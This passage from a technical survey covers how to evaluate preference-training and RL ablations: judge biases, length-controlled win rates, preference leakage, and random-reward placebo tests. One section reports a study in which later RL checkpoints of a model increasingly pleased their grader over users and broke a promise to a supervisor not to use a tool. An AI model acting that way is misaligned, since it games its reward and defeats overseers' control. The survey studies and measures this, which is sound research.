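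Newer judges have a similar weakness. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, before and after small edits to the claims. Human annotators had decided which edits should change the verdict. The judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't have mattered, but changed it for only 31.9% of those that should have, and for just 21% when the edit removed a hedge such as "may". The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it rarely reacted to harmless edits, which also makes it less sensitive to real ones. If a new critic taught a policy to state its uncertainty properly, a win rate from judges like these might barely change.

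Evidence on formatting and length is less consistent. Format changes flipped only 2.9% of verdicts in Chen's study, but those items were short claims. Formatting did affect verdicts in Li and colleagues' preference-leakage experiments on full answers, where removing formatting habits reduced one pair of judges' bias about as much as removing stylistic habits. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested, whereas work from 2023 had attributed 20–40% of the variance to verbosity bias. Current judges may well be better at ignoring padding, but they can still prefer longer answers that say more, and a policy that has learned to write such answers will gain from that preference.

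### Removing length by regression

The length-controlled win rate is an estimate of what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed it for AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with model $m$, baseline $b$ and prompt $x$:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big).$$

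The first term measures how much better the model is in general. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference across prompts, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is how strongly length affects the verdicts. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so the 500th extra word has less effect than the 50th. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and $\psi$ allows a model to do relatively better or worse on difficult prompts.

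The fitting takes two steps. A joint regression across all models on the leaderboard first estimates $\gamma_x$. A separate regression for each model then estimates the other terms, so adding a new model doesn't change anyone else's score. To get the controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average over the prompts:

$$\text{WR}_{\text{LC}} = 100\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

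A hypothetical policy has model and prompt terms that add up to 0.2 on every prompt, and this sum is its quality term. Its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and $\phi$ is 0.79, so the length term is $0.79 \times \tanh(1) = 0.6$. The raw win rate is $\sigma(0.8)$, or 69%, and the controlled one is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%. If removing the reward model from the pipeline lowers the length term to 0.1 and leaves the quality term at 0.2, the controlled win rate stays at 55% but the raw one drops to 57%, which makes the reward model look as if it's worth 12 points.

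The correction removes much of the benefit of verbosity. When Dubois and colleagues asked AlpacaEval's baseline, a GPT-4 model, to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its corrected win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98, though this improvement is suggestive at best (p = 0.07).

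Someone can also game the regression by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters, because the regression then attributes their losses to length. A set of GPT-4 answers altered this way had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. A small penalty on $\phi$ lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%, which is still far too high.

The formula can also fail in the opposite direction, by undercorrecting for length, and this matters more for ablations. The regression estimates the effect of length from how the length gap between the two answers varies across prompts. If training makes a policy longer than the baseline by a wide and steady margin, the $\tanh$ is close to 1 on every prompt, and the regression can't distinguish a longer policy from a better one. The penalty on $\phi$ then pushes the length effect into the model term, so the controlled win rate keeps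 much of the bonus for length. Before relying on the correction, it's worth checking that the new policy's answers are sometimes shorter than the baseline's.

### Matching lengths instead

Another approach is to compare answers of similar length. For the AdapAlpaca benchmark, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length ranges, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000, and compared each model answer with the reference in the same range. They then measured the gain from DPO on Tülu 2 with and without this length matching.

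| Tülu 2 size | Gain from DPO, usual reference | Gain from DPO, matched reference |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 13B | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 70B | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Matching for length removed between a sixth and a third of the gain, so most of the gain doesn't seem to come from length. But the SFT models averaged about 190 words and the DPO models about 275, so many answers must have moved from the first range to the second, where they were compared with a different reference. If GPT-4 writes better answers when they can be longer, the matched comparison understates DPO's effect. The ranges are also wide enough that a 210-word answer could be matched with a 390-word one.

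For an ablation, a more direct option is to compare the two versions of the policy with each other on prompts where their answers differ in length by no more than, say, 10%. This needs no regression, but it discards the other prompts, and those that remain may be unusual, such as factual questions with short answers. Restricting length in only one direction can also reverse a length bias. In RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the correct answer had to be no longer than the wrong one, and Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer was then correct in 59.7% of pairs.

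Hu and colleagues also compared both methods with human votes, using GPT-4 answers written under three prompts. The figures are percentage win rates.

| Prompt asks for | People, usual reference | Raw judge | Length-controlled judge | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed answers | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
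| Detail, relevance and logic | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

They conclude that length control is unreliable because its figures are far from the human votes in the first column. But those people saw answers of unequal length, and the controlled win rate is an estimate for equal lengths, so the human votes on length-matched answers are a fairer comparison. Measured against those votes, the error shrinks from 24.4 points to 5.6 for concise answers and from 7.5 to 1.9 for detailed ones. The last row is still a problem for length control, which rates those answers as no better than the baseline's even though people preferred them 58.9% of the time at matched lengths.

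### When longer answers say more

A common objection to length control is that longer answers often contain more of what the reader wants, and that last row supports it. The leaf answer that explains chlorophyll is better than the one that gives cold nights as the cause, partly because it has room for an explanation. If a signal trains a policy to answer more fully, extra length is part of how the policy improved, so controlling for length also removes some of the improvement.

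There is evidence that judges respond to the content of the extra words. When Hu and colleagues repeated each GPT-4 answer three times, the win rate fell below 50%, whereas asking for detail raised it. It is also hard to add words without adding content. Chen and colleagues tried to pad sentences with empty phrases such as "as is well known", but for 67.4% of the first 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought the claim had changed. For many prompts, it may therefore be impossible to shorten an answer without changing its content.

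A judge isn't burdened by reading a long answer the way a user is. A 400-word answer on the chemistry of leaf pigments might win a comparison but annoy the person who asked. Dubois and colleagues describe the equal-length comparison as a simplifying assumption.

The two win rates answer different questions, and a report on an ablation should give both. The raw win rate is the better guide to whether the judge prefers the new policy for any reason, including fuller answers. The controlled one is closer to whether the signal taught the policy anything apart from length. If the raw gain is 12 points and the controlled gain is zero, the signal changed how much the policy writes. Readers with limited time, or a check of whether the added sentences are correct and relevant, can then settle whether that's an improvement. (Training on a reward for length alone tests the same suspicion from the other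 side.)

### Benchmarks with checkable answers

A benchmark with known answers doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark) to test whether the methods that judges liked also improved scores on such benchmarks. It combines 19 existing benchmarks, with 152,380 questions, and reports average accuracy for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The researchers trained or collected versions of Llama 3 8B and scored them on SOS-Bench and, with a GPT-4 judge, on Arena-Hard. The table shows the results when DPO followed SFT on three different datasets.

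| SFT data | Arena-Hard | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's scores rose sharply every time, while knowledge scores fell slightly. The changes in instruction following are smaller than the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Safety is the exception, since the model with the largest gain on Arena-Hard also became five points safer. A reader who saw only the first column would conclude that DPO more than doubled the Magpie model's quality.

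Feuer and colleagues also compared leaderboard results for eight leading models. Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena votes but only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of questions with known answers. This is weak evidence by itself, because with eight models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. The human votes correlated at only 0.68 and 0.65 with the same two benchmarks. Part of the gap therefore seems to arise because voters don't always prefer correct answers, and that part would remain even if a judge copied human voters perfectly.

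The DPO result still holds, but more narrowly. All three DPO runs used UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and chat preferences aren't an obvious way to teach a model facts. Djuhera's programming pairs did make a model better at programming, so DPO can improve checkable skills when the pairs are about those skills. The finding of a broad bias towards verbose answers now looks weakest, because *Reliability without Validity* reports much lower figures. The finding that judges penalise errors too lightly looks more durable, since Chen and colleagues found much the same insensitivity two years later with different judges and a different method.

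Feuer and colleagues also reported that, across four judges, a model's style score correlated almost perfectly with its overall score (0.999, against 0.88 for correctness). This correlation may overstate how much style influenced the verdict. The same instructions asked the judge for the overall verdict and for the scores on each criterion, so a good overall impression could have raised the style score.

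Checkable benchmarks don't measure whether an explanation is clear or an email is tactful, so a policy that improved only at those things would show no gain. Style can also affect the scores. If a script looks for the final answer in a fixed place, a policy can gain points by learning to put it there. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong is usually enough to find out whether the script is rejecting correct answers because of where they appear.

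### Judges related to the teacher

Judges can favour models trained on their own text, a bias Li and colleagues call preference leakage, and it is hard to avoid just by switching judges. Leakage was 23.6% when the GPT-4o and Gemini teachers were also the judges, and still 8.9% when their close relatives, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged instead. It fell to 2.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, although weaker judges may also make more random errors, which would lower the leakage score.

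Leakage can also pass through an intermediate model. In another experiment, a Mistral model trained on a teacher's answers wrote the training data for a new student, and the original teacher's bias towards that student was about as strong as before, at 19–22%. If GPT-4o wrote some of an open model's training data, then using that model as the teacher and GPT-4o as the judge may therefore cause leakage. The leakage score rose with the share of the related model's text in the training mix, with no safe threshold, and was higher on subjective questions than on mathematics.

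A positive leakage score shows that two judges disagree in favour of their own students, but not which judge is wrong. To find out, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with human votes on comparisons that involved its students, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's mistakes favoured its students by 17.8 points. Instructing it to avoid the bias didn't help (18.3), nor did paraphrasing the answers (18.7), even though rewriting had roughly halved the leakage score in their other test. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples cut the bias to 7.3 points.

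Most of the leakage cancels in an ablation where every version of the pipeline learns from the same teacher. If the ablation replaces GPT-4o with Gemini as teacher, all of the leakage affects the measured difference between the two versions, and a GPT-4o judge would make GPT-4o look like the better teacher. The safest judge for that comparison is a model from a third family. If none is available, using one judge from each teacher's family gives a rough range for the difference.

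### Human comparison

Human votes avoid leakage in the strict sense, since no person wrote the teacher's answers, but people also respond to length and presentation. In Hu's study, people chose the concise answers only 10.8% of the time when the alternative was a longer reference. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences. Replacing the judge with people therefore separates quality from style only if the comparison also controls for style.

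Agreement with human votes is also a weaker check on judge models than it appears. Predictors that Chen and colleagues built using only surface features reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons. A judge could therefore match about two-thirds of the votes without following the content, though the voters didn't necessarily rely on surface features, because better answers may also look different. Some agreement also happens by chance. On two-way choices, 80% agreement is only 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, correcting for chance lowered every judge's agreement by 33–41 points.

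In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues argue that many human ratings are too inconsistent to serve as a standard. Their main example is SummEval, a collection of summary ratings. The original raters compared the fluency of five summaries at a time, on a scale from 1 to 5. Later papers that used these ratings to validate judge models had the judges rate summaries singly or in pairs, on scales ranging from 1–3 to 1–100. One of these papers didn't define fluency. These differences make a high correlation between the judges' ratings and the human ratings difficult to interpret.

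People do better with a narrow question. Chen's annotators only had to decide whether one sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed, and any two of them agreed about 85% of the time. But one annotator counted an added description as a stronger claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never did. For an ablation, "Which answer contains a factual error?" is more useful than "Which answer is better?" if the annotators have the time and knowledge to check.

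### Testing whether a model is pleasing its grader

A policy can also do well on all of these measures because it has learned to produce whatever it expects a grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what users want, this policy's answers look the same as those of a policy that is trying to help. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of policy in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believe about their graders.

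They trained two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(R_{\text{grader}}) - \text{logit}(R_{\text{users}}), \qquad \text{logit}(R) = \log\frac{R}{1-R},$$

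where $R_{\text{grader}}$ is the rate of comprehensions when the grader is the one that wants them, and $R_{\text{users}}$ the rate when users are. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to set the two against each other because a model that learned only about the grader might reasonably assume that users want the same thing.

To test the method, the researchers trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right target each time. On three other tests, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to weak training, which is plausible, but the result suggests that changes in the gap from one model to another are easier to trust than the size of any single gap.

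The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and a control (fictional EU law), while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned that these preferences were swapped. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

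This is good evidence that training can teach a model to please its grader, and ordinary scores would not have shown it. The evidence comes from one run and mostly from short coding tasks. The signal was automatic grading during reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that DPO or a learned reward model has the same effect. The method took a lot of adjustment to work, and Højmark and colleagues warn that finding no gap in a new model could just mean that the documents had failed.

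The same test could compare a pipeline with and without a reward model, to see whether the reward model makes the policy more sensitive to its estimate of the grader's preferences. The full design needs 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, but a smaller design with one coding habit and one pair of authorities needs only two.

### Picking measures that fail in different ways

A second measure adds little if the same flaw affects both. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time reach 90% by majority vote if their errors are independent, but stay at 80% if they all make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) accordingly treats the correlation between judges' errors as a separate part of reliability. Three judges that all overlook a missing hedge are, for that purpose, one judge. A practical procedure looks like this:

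1. List what the signal could change besides quality, then measure it. Average length, the share of answers with lists or bold text, and the number of hedges are all cheap to count. If a feature is the same in both versions of the pipeline, it can't explain the gain.
2. Choose a judge from a different family than the teacher and critic. Use the same model version and instructions for every version of the pipeline, run the judge at least twice, and report both raw and length-controlled win rates.
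3. Add a checkable benchmark for the skill that the signal should improve and another for a skill that it might damage, as Djuhera's programming pairs did with science questions.
4. Test the measures before using them. Take a hundred of the baseline's answers and make one copy with a factual error in each, one with padding and one with different formatting. A judge that doesn't penalise the errors can't detect an improvement in accuracy, however many prompts it sees.
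5. Use people where the measures disagree. They should see the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and answer one narrow question.
6. If the signal is a reward or grade that the policy could learn to anticipate, consider a small version of the test for grader-pleasing.

The pattern across measures then narrows down the explanation:

| Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Checkable benchmark | Likely explanation | Next check |
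|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Flat | Longer answers | Whether the added text is correct and useful |
| Up | Up | Flat | Better open-ended answers, or a style the judge likes | An unrelated judge, and plain-text versions of the answers |
| Up | Up | Up | Better quality | Whether the benchmark gain is only in the answer format |
| Flat | Flat | Up | A skill the judge overlooks, or one offset by worse style | Human comparison on correctness |
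| Up with one judge only | Up with that judge only | Flat | Preference leakage | That judge's relation to the teacher |

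## Checking that the labels or rewards carry information

Once an ablation has a reliable measure, the easiest way to test a label or reward is to replace it with a placebo (random, reversed or constant values) and train again. If a critic's labels raised the win rate because they marked the better answers, random labels shouldn't raise it as much.

### What each result implies

Suppose that labels mark the better answer with probability $a$, and that their errors are random. Let $d$ be the better answer's implicit reward in DPO minus the worse answer's. The average DPO loss is then

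$$-a\log\sigma(d) - (1-a)\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(d) = a$. Labels that are 90% accurate therefore push $d$ towards 2.2, and labels that are 60% accurate push it towards 0.4. Coin flips push it towards zero, its value before training, and reversed labels push it below zero. A policy trained on coin flips can still memorise individual labels, so it won't stay exactly where it started.

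Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, use a similar quantity for rewards of 0 or 1:

$$J = 1 - P(\text{reward}=1\mid\text{wrong}) - P(\text{reward}=0\mid\text{right}).$$

One measure of whether rewards carry information is the average reward for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. With rewards of 0 and 1, the difference is 1 if the rewards match correctness perfectly, −1 if they are reversed, and 0 if they are random or constant. Random rewards still change the policy's weights, though, while a constant reward makes every GRPO advantage zero. If the evaluation score changes under a constant reward, the cause is noise in the evaluation or a bug.

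| Real signal | Random signal | Reversed signal | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Down | The gain depends on the signal's information |
| Up | Up, but less | Flat or down | Part of the gain needs no information |
| Up | Up as much | Up | Almost any training raises this score on this model |
| Flat | Down | Down | Random labels do damage, and real ones only avoid it |
| Flat | Flat | Down | The labels are informative, but the policy has little left to learn from them |
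| Flat | Flat | Flat | The training is too weak or the measure too insensitive |

If a model trained on a critic's labels outscores one trained on coin-flip labels, the critic's labels contain something that raises the score, but it could still be a shortcut such as length. Coin-flip labels also remove any contrast between the models that wrote the answers. When a larger model wrote one answer in each pair, the critic's labels should therefore also have to outperform labels that always favor the larger model's answer.

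### Random labels in preference training

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) describes a way to expand 500 human-labelled pairs into a much larger dataset. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. They then used the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, its labels matched the original ones about 58–62% of the time.

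They then trained policies on the probe's labels, the original labels and random labels, and had a Qwen 2.5 model judge answers to 500 prompts. The table gives the win and loss percentages for the probe-label policy after DPO on HH-RLHF. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | Against original labels | Against random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 31.6 – 65.6 | 47.6 – 42.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.0 – 67.0 | 36.0 – 32.8 |
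| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6 – 60.6 | 39.2 – 32.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.9 – 62.7 | 37.8 – 32.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 17.0 – 63.0 | 25.8 – 29.2 |

The original labels clearly carry information that the probe's labels lack. In one test on HH-RLHF, DPO on original labels overtook DPO on the 50,000 probe-labelled pairs once it had between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels, for four of the five models. The probe's advantage over random labels is much less certain. The paper reports figures of 57–71% against random labels, but these combine wins and ties. Without the ties, the four leads are only 3 to 7 points, and each is smaller than its margin of error of 7 to 8 points.

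Results from other training methods show why a placebo test also needs a comparison with the starting checkpoint. With Gemma on HH-RLHF, KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, did far better with probe labels than with random labels, winning by 73.8% to 1.8%. But KTO with probe labels beat the SFT checkpoint by only 43.6% to 41.4%, so most of the first gap seems to come from random labels making the model worse.

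IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, gave the opposite result. On two other datasets, Nectar and UltraFeedback, random labels beat probe labels in all ten comparisons, once by 91.8% to 1.8%. The probe's labels did carry information, matching the originals on Nectar 75–80% of the time. At these settings, IPO may have moved the policy too far when the labels were consistent, whereas random labels mostly cancel out and leave it near its starting point. Consistent with this, Gemma trained with IPO on probe labels lost to its own SFT checkpoint on HH-RLHF, by 67.6% to 21.4%. The noise may therefore have helped by weakening a harmful update, although Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels.

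Four people also compared 250 pairs of answers, or about 42 for each of six match-ups. With DPO, they preferred policies trained on the original labels to those trained on probe labels by about three to one. For Llama, probe and random labels tied at 28.1% each, although the paper describes the probe as clearly better. For Gemma, the probe led by 42% to 28%, which could easily be chance with so few pairs. People and the judge disagreed on both IPO match-ups, although the paper reports that they agreed on the direction of all six results. In the IPO match-up between probe and random labels, people preferred the probe-label policy by 52.6% to 26.3%, while the judge preferred the random-label policy by 53.8% to 28.2%.

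### Judge verdicts that are close to coin flips

A pipeline can also produce uninformative labels or rewards by accident, if its critic can't tell which answers are better. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is the worse one. On average, the judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after seeing each pair in both orders.

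To test such verdicts as training labels, they labelled the same pool of pairs with a judge's verdicts, with a probe on the judge's activations, and with human ("gold") labels. The verdicts were right for 53% of pairs. They then trained small policies with DPO on each set of labels and measured accuracy on held-out human-labelled pairs, where chance is 50%.

| Labels | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|
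| Judge's verdicts | 0.463 | 0.625 |
| Probe on the judge's activations | 0.787 | 0.775 |
| Human labels | 0.825 | 0.863 |

The smaller policy's test had only 80 pairs, so 0.463 is consistent with guessing, and the test is too small to distinguish 0.787 from 0.825. But the gap between the verdicts and the probe labels is far too large to be chance. The judge evidently contained information about which answer was better that its verdicts didn't reflect. A team that used those verdicts could have wrongly concluded that preference training doesn't work on such data.

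It's less clear that the successful policies learned about quality. Always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on these items, about as often as the policies trained on probe or human labels. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the average accuracy of this kind of probe fell from 75.8% to 61.0%. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 50.0%. The probe therefore picks up something beyond those features, but much less than its raw accuracy suggests.

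The problem is also specific to hard items. On RewardBench 2, policies trained on verdicts already scored 0.906 to 0.940, and probe labels added only 0.011 to 0.025. Before switching to a better critic, a team can test its current one on 200 human-labelled pairs like those used in training. This estimates the critic's accuracy to within about 7 points, which is enough to detect labels that are close to random.

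### Random rewards on maths problems

The best-known placebo result comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not preference training. In this method, a program checks the final answer to a problem, and there are no preference pairs, critic or learned reward model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models with GRPO, changing only the reward rule. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and gained as follows.

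| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards happening to land on right answers can't explain the gain from coin-flip rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are too. Changing the chance of a reward to 70%, 30% or 0.1% still led to gains of 15–20 points. With the chance set to zero, every answer got the same reward and the model learned nothing, as expected.

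Random, incorrect and format rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by about 10 points. On AIME 2025, which took place after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed its score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. The gains also didn't carry over to other model families. OLMo 2 models improved clearly only with correct rewards, and random rewards left Llama models flat or made them worse.

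### Competing explanations

Shao and colleagues think that clipping in GRPO amplifies habits the model already has. Random rewards push each answer up as often as down. But clipping limits a token's growth in each batch to 20% of its current probability, so a token at 0.80 can gain 0.16 while one at 0.05 can gain only 0.01. Over many batches, this could favour what the model already tends to write.

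Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run any. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without fine-tuning. Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced the same steady rise, though the results varied widely with the seed.

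Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same main settings and got a different result. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and models trained without it often improved, while models trained with it sometimes got worse. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio is weaker evidence than the runs, because random changes tend to cancel over hundreds of updates, while a consistent bias from clipping would not. If random rewards can help without clipping, as these runs suggest, clipping isn't necessary for the gain.

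Another explanation is that the test questions were in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any questions from LiveMathBench, a newer test. When the researchers trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model.

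Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to Qwen, but the full text, including the questions, became less so. Both became less predictable to Llama and OLMo. They also traced the effect to particular layers and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling some of those layers' neurons. However, they treated questions that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, which partly assumes that the gains come from recall. Some of the largest gains were also on MinervaMath, although Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete only 0.37% of its questions. Recall probably explains some of the MATH-500 gain, but it doesn't explain the MinervaMath gain well.

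A low starting score may account for more of the gain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template than without it, and that much of the apparent gain from training was only a return to their scores without the template. Shao's team reported in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardised results, and argue that a trained model should at least beat the well-prompted untrained model.

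Chen, Li and colleagues attribute the gains to model strength instead. In their experiments, random rewards helped a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers but not the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, although Shao's team did see that model improve slowly. The Llama result shows that the effect isn't unique to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out memorization, because the paper describes both the Llama model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500.

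Their theory also leaves a gap. In a group of $G$ answers with $n_c$ correct ones, random rewards lose on average

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

of the push towards correct answers. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But this is exactly the push that perfect rewards would have given, so the average net push is zero however strong the model is. The theory can explain why training is smoother for strong models, but not why they improve.

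### Random rewards as a test of dormant ability

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used random rewards to measure what a model can almost do already. They trained checkpoints from different points in OLMo 2 7B's development on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Early checkpoints improved little even with correct rewards. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. Shortly after mid-training began, which adds more carefully selected data, random rewards added 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%.

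Memorised test questions can't explain gains on new problems, and the quality of the sampled answers doesn't fully explain them either. Something about the model being trained also matters. In another experiment, the researchers trained the end-of-pretraining and mid-training checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards, and the mid-training checkpoint gained more whichever checkpoint the answers came from. With answers from the pretraining checkpoint, the mid-training checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the pretraining checkpoint gained 0.6. With answers from the mid-training checkpoint, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9.

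The prompt also mattered. When the team replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best run of another mid-training checkpoint still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run went above 23%. A model can't learn to solve a problem it never sees, so this training may have strengthened a general way of answering, such as working step by step and giving the final number in the right format. Mao and colleagues accept that the change could be this shallow.

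The results varied widely between runs. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average reached 59.0–77.5%, and the other four ended, on average, close to where they had started. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Picking the best of several placebo runs by test score uses the correct answers to make the selection, so the average is the fairer figure.

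Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of these gains an open question. The experiments suggest that it varies by model and benchmark, but that each model drew on knowledge or skills it already had. Qwen's gain on MATH-500 plausibly comes from memory, while OLMo 2's gain on new problems more plausibly comes from better use of existing skills. A poor starting prompt can inflate either gain.

### Choosing models and benchmarks for a placebo

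A placebo test should therefore cover at least two model families, because the result from a single model can mislead in either direction. The benchmarks should also be newer than the models. Suppose a new reward adds 10 points to model A and 6 to model B, while random rewards add 8 points to A and none to B. The reward's information then adds about 2 points on A and 6 on B. A paper that tested only A, without a placebo, would report a 10-point gain even though most of it didn't come from that information. This is a real risk, since of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

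If no benchmark is new enough, researchers can use freshly generated problems instead. They can also use the truncated-question test to find which older benchmarks a model has memorised. The baseline should be the starting checkpoint with its best ordinary prompt.

The maths results apply most directly to pipelines that use GRPO or PPO with a learned reward model, because those also use clipping and train on fresh answers. For these pipelines, the best placebo is to shuffle the reward model's scores among the answers to each prompt. Unlike coin flips, shuffling keeps the spread of scores, and hence the sizes of the GRPO advantages, exactly the same. DPO has no clipping of this kind and trains on fixed answers, so there is less reason to expect large gains from random labels, but the test takes just as little compute.

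Adding noise in steps can also show how accurate the labels need to be. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. A good final score is therefore weak evidence that the labels were accurate, and a critic that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for another.

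## Testing whether longer answers explain the gain

Random labels and shuffled scores remove a reward's preference for length along with everything else in it, so a reward that outperforms them may only have trained the policy to write longer answers. Singhal and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by comparing rewards among answers of similar length, training a policy on length alone, and picking the longest of several answers without further training.

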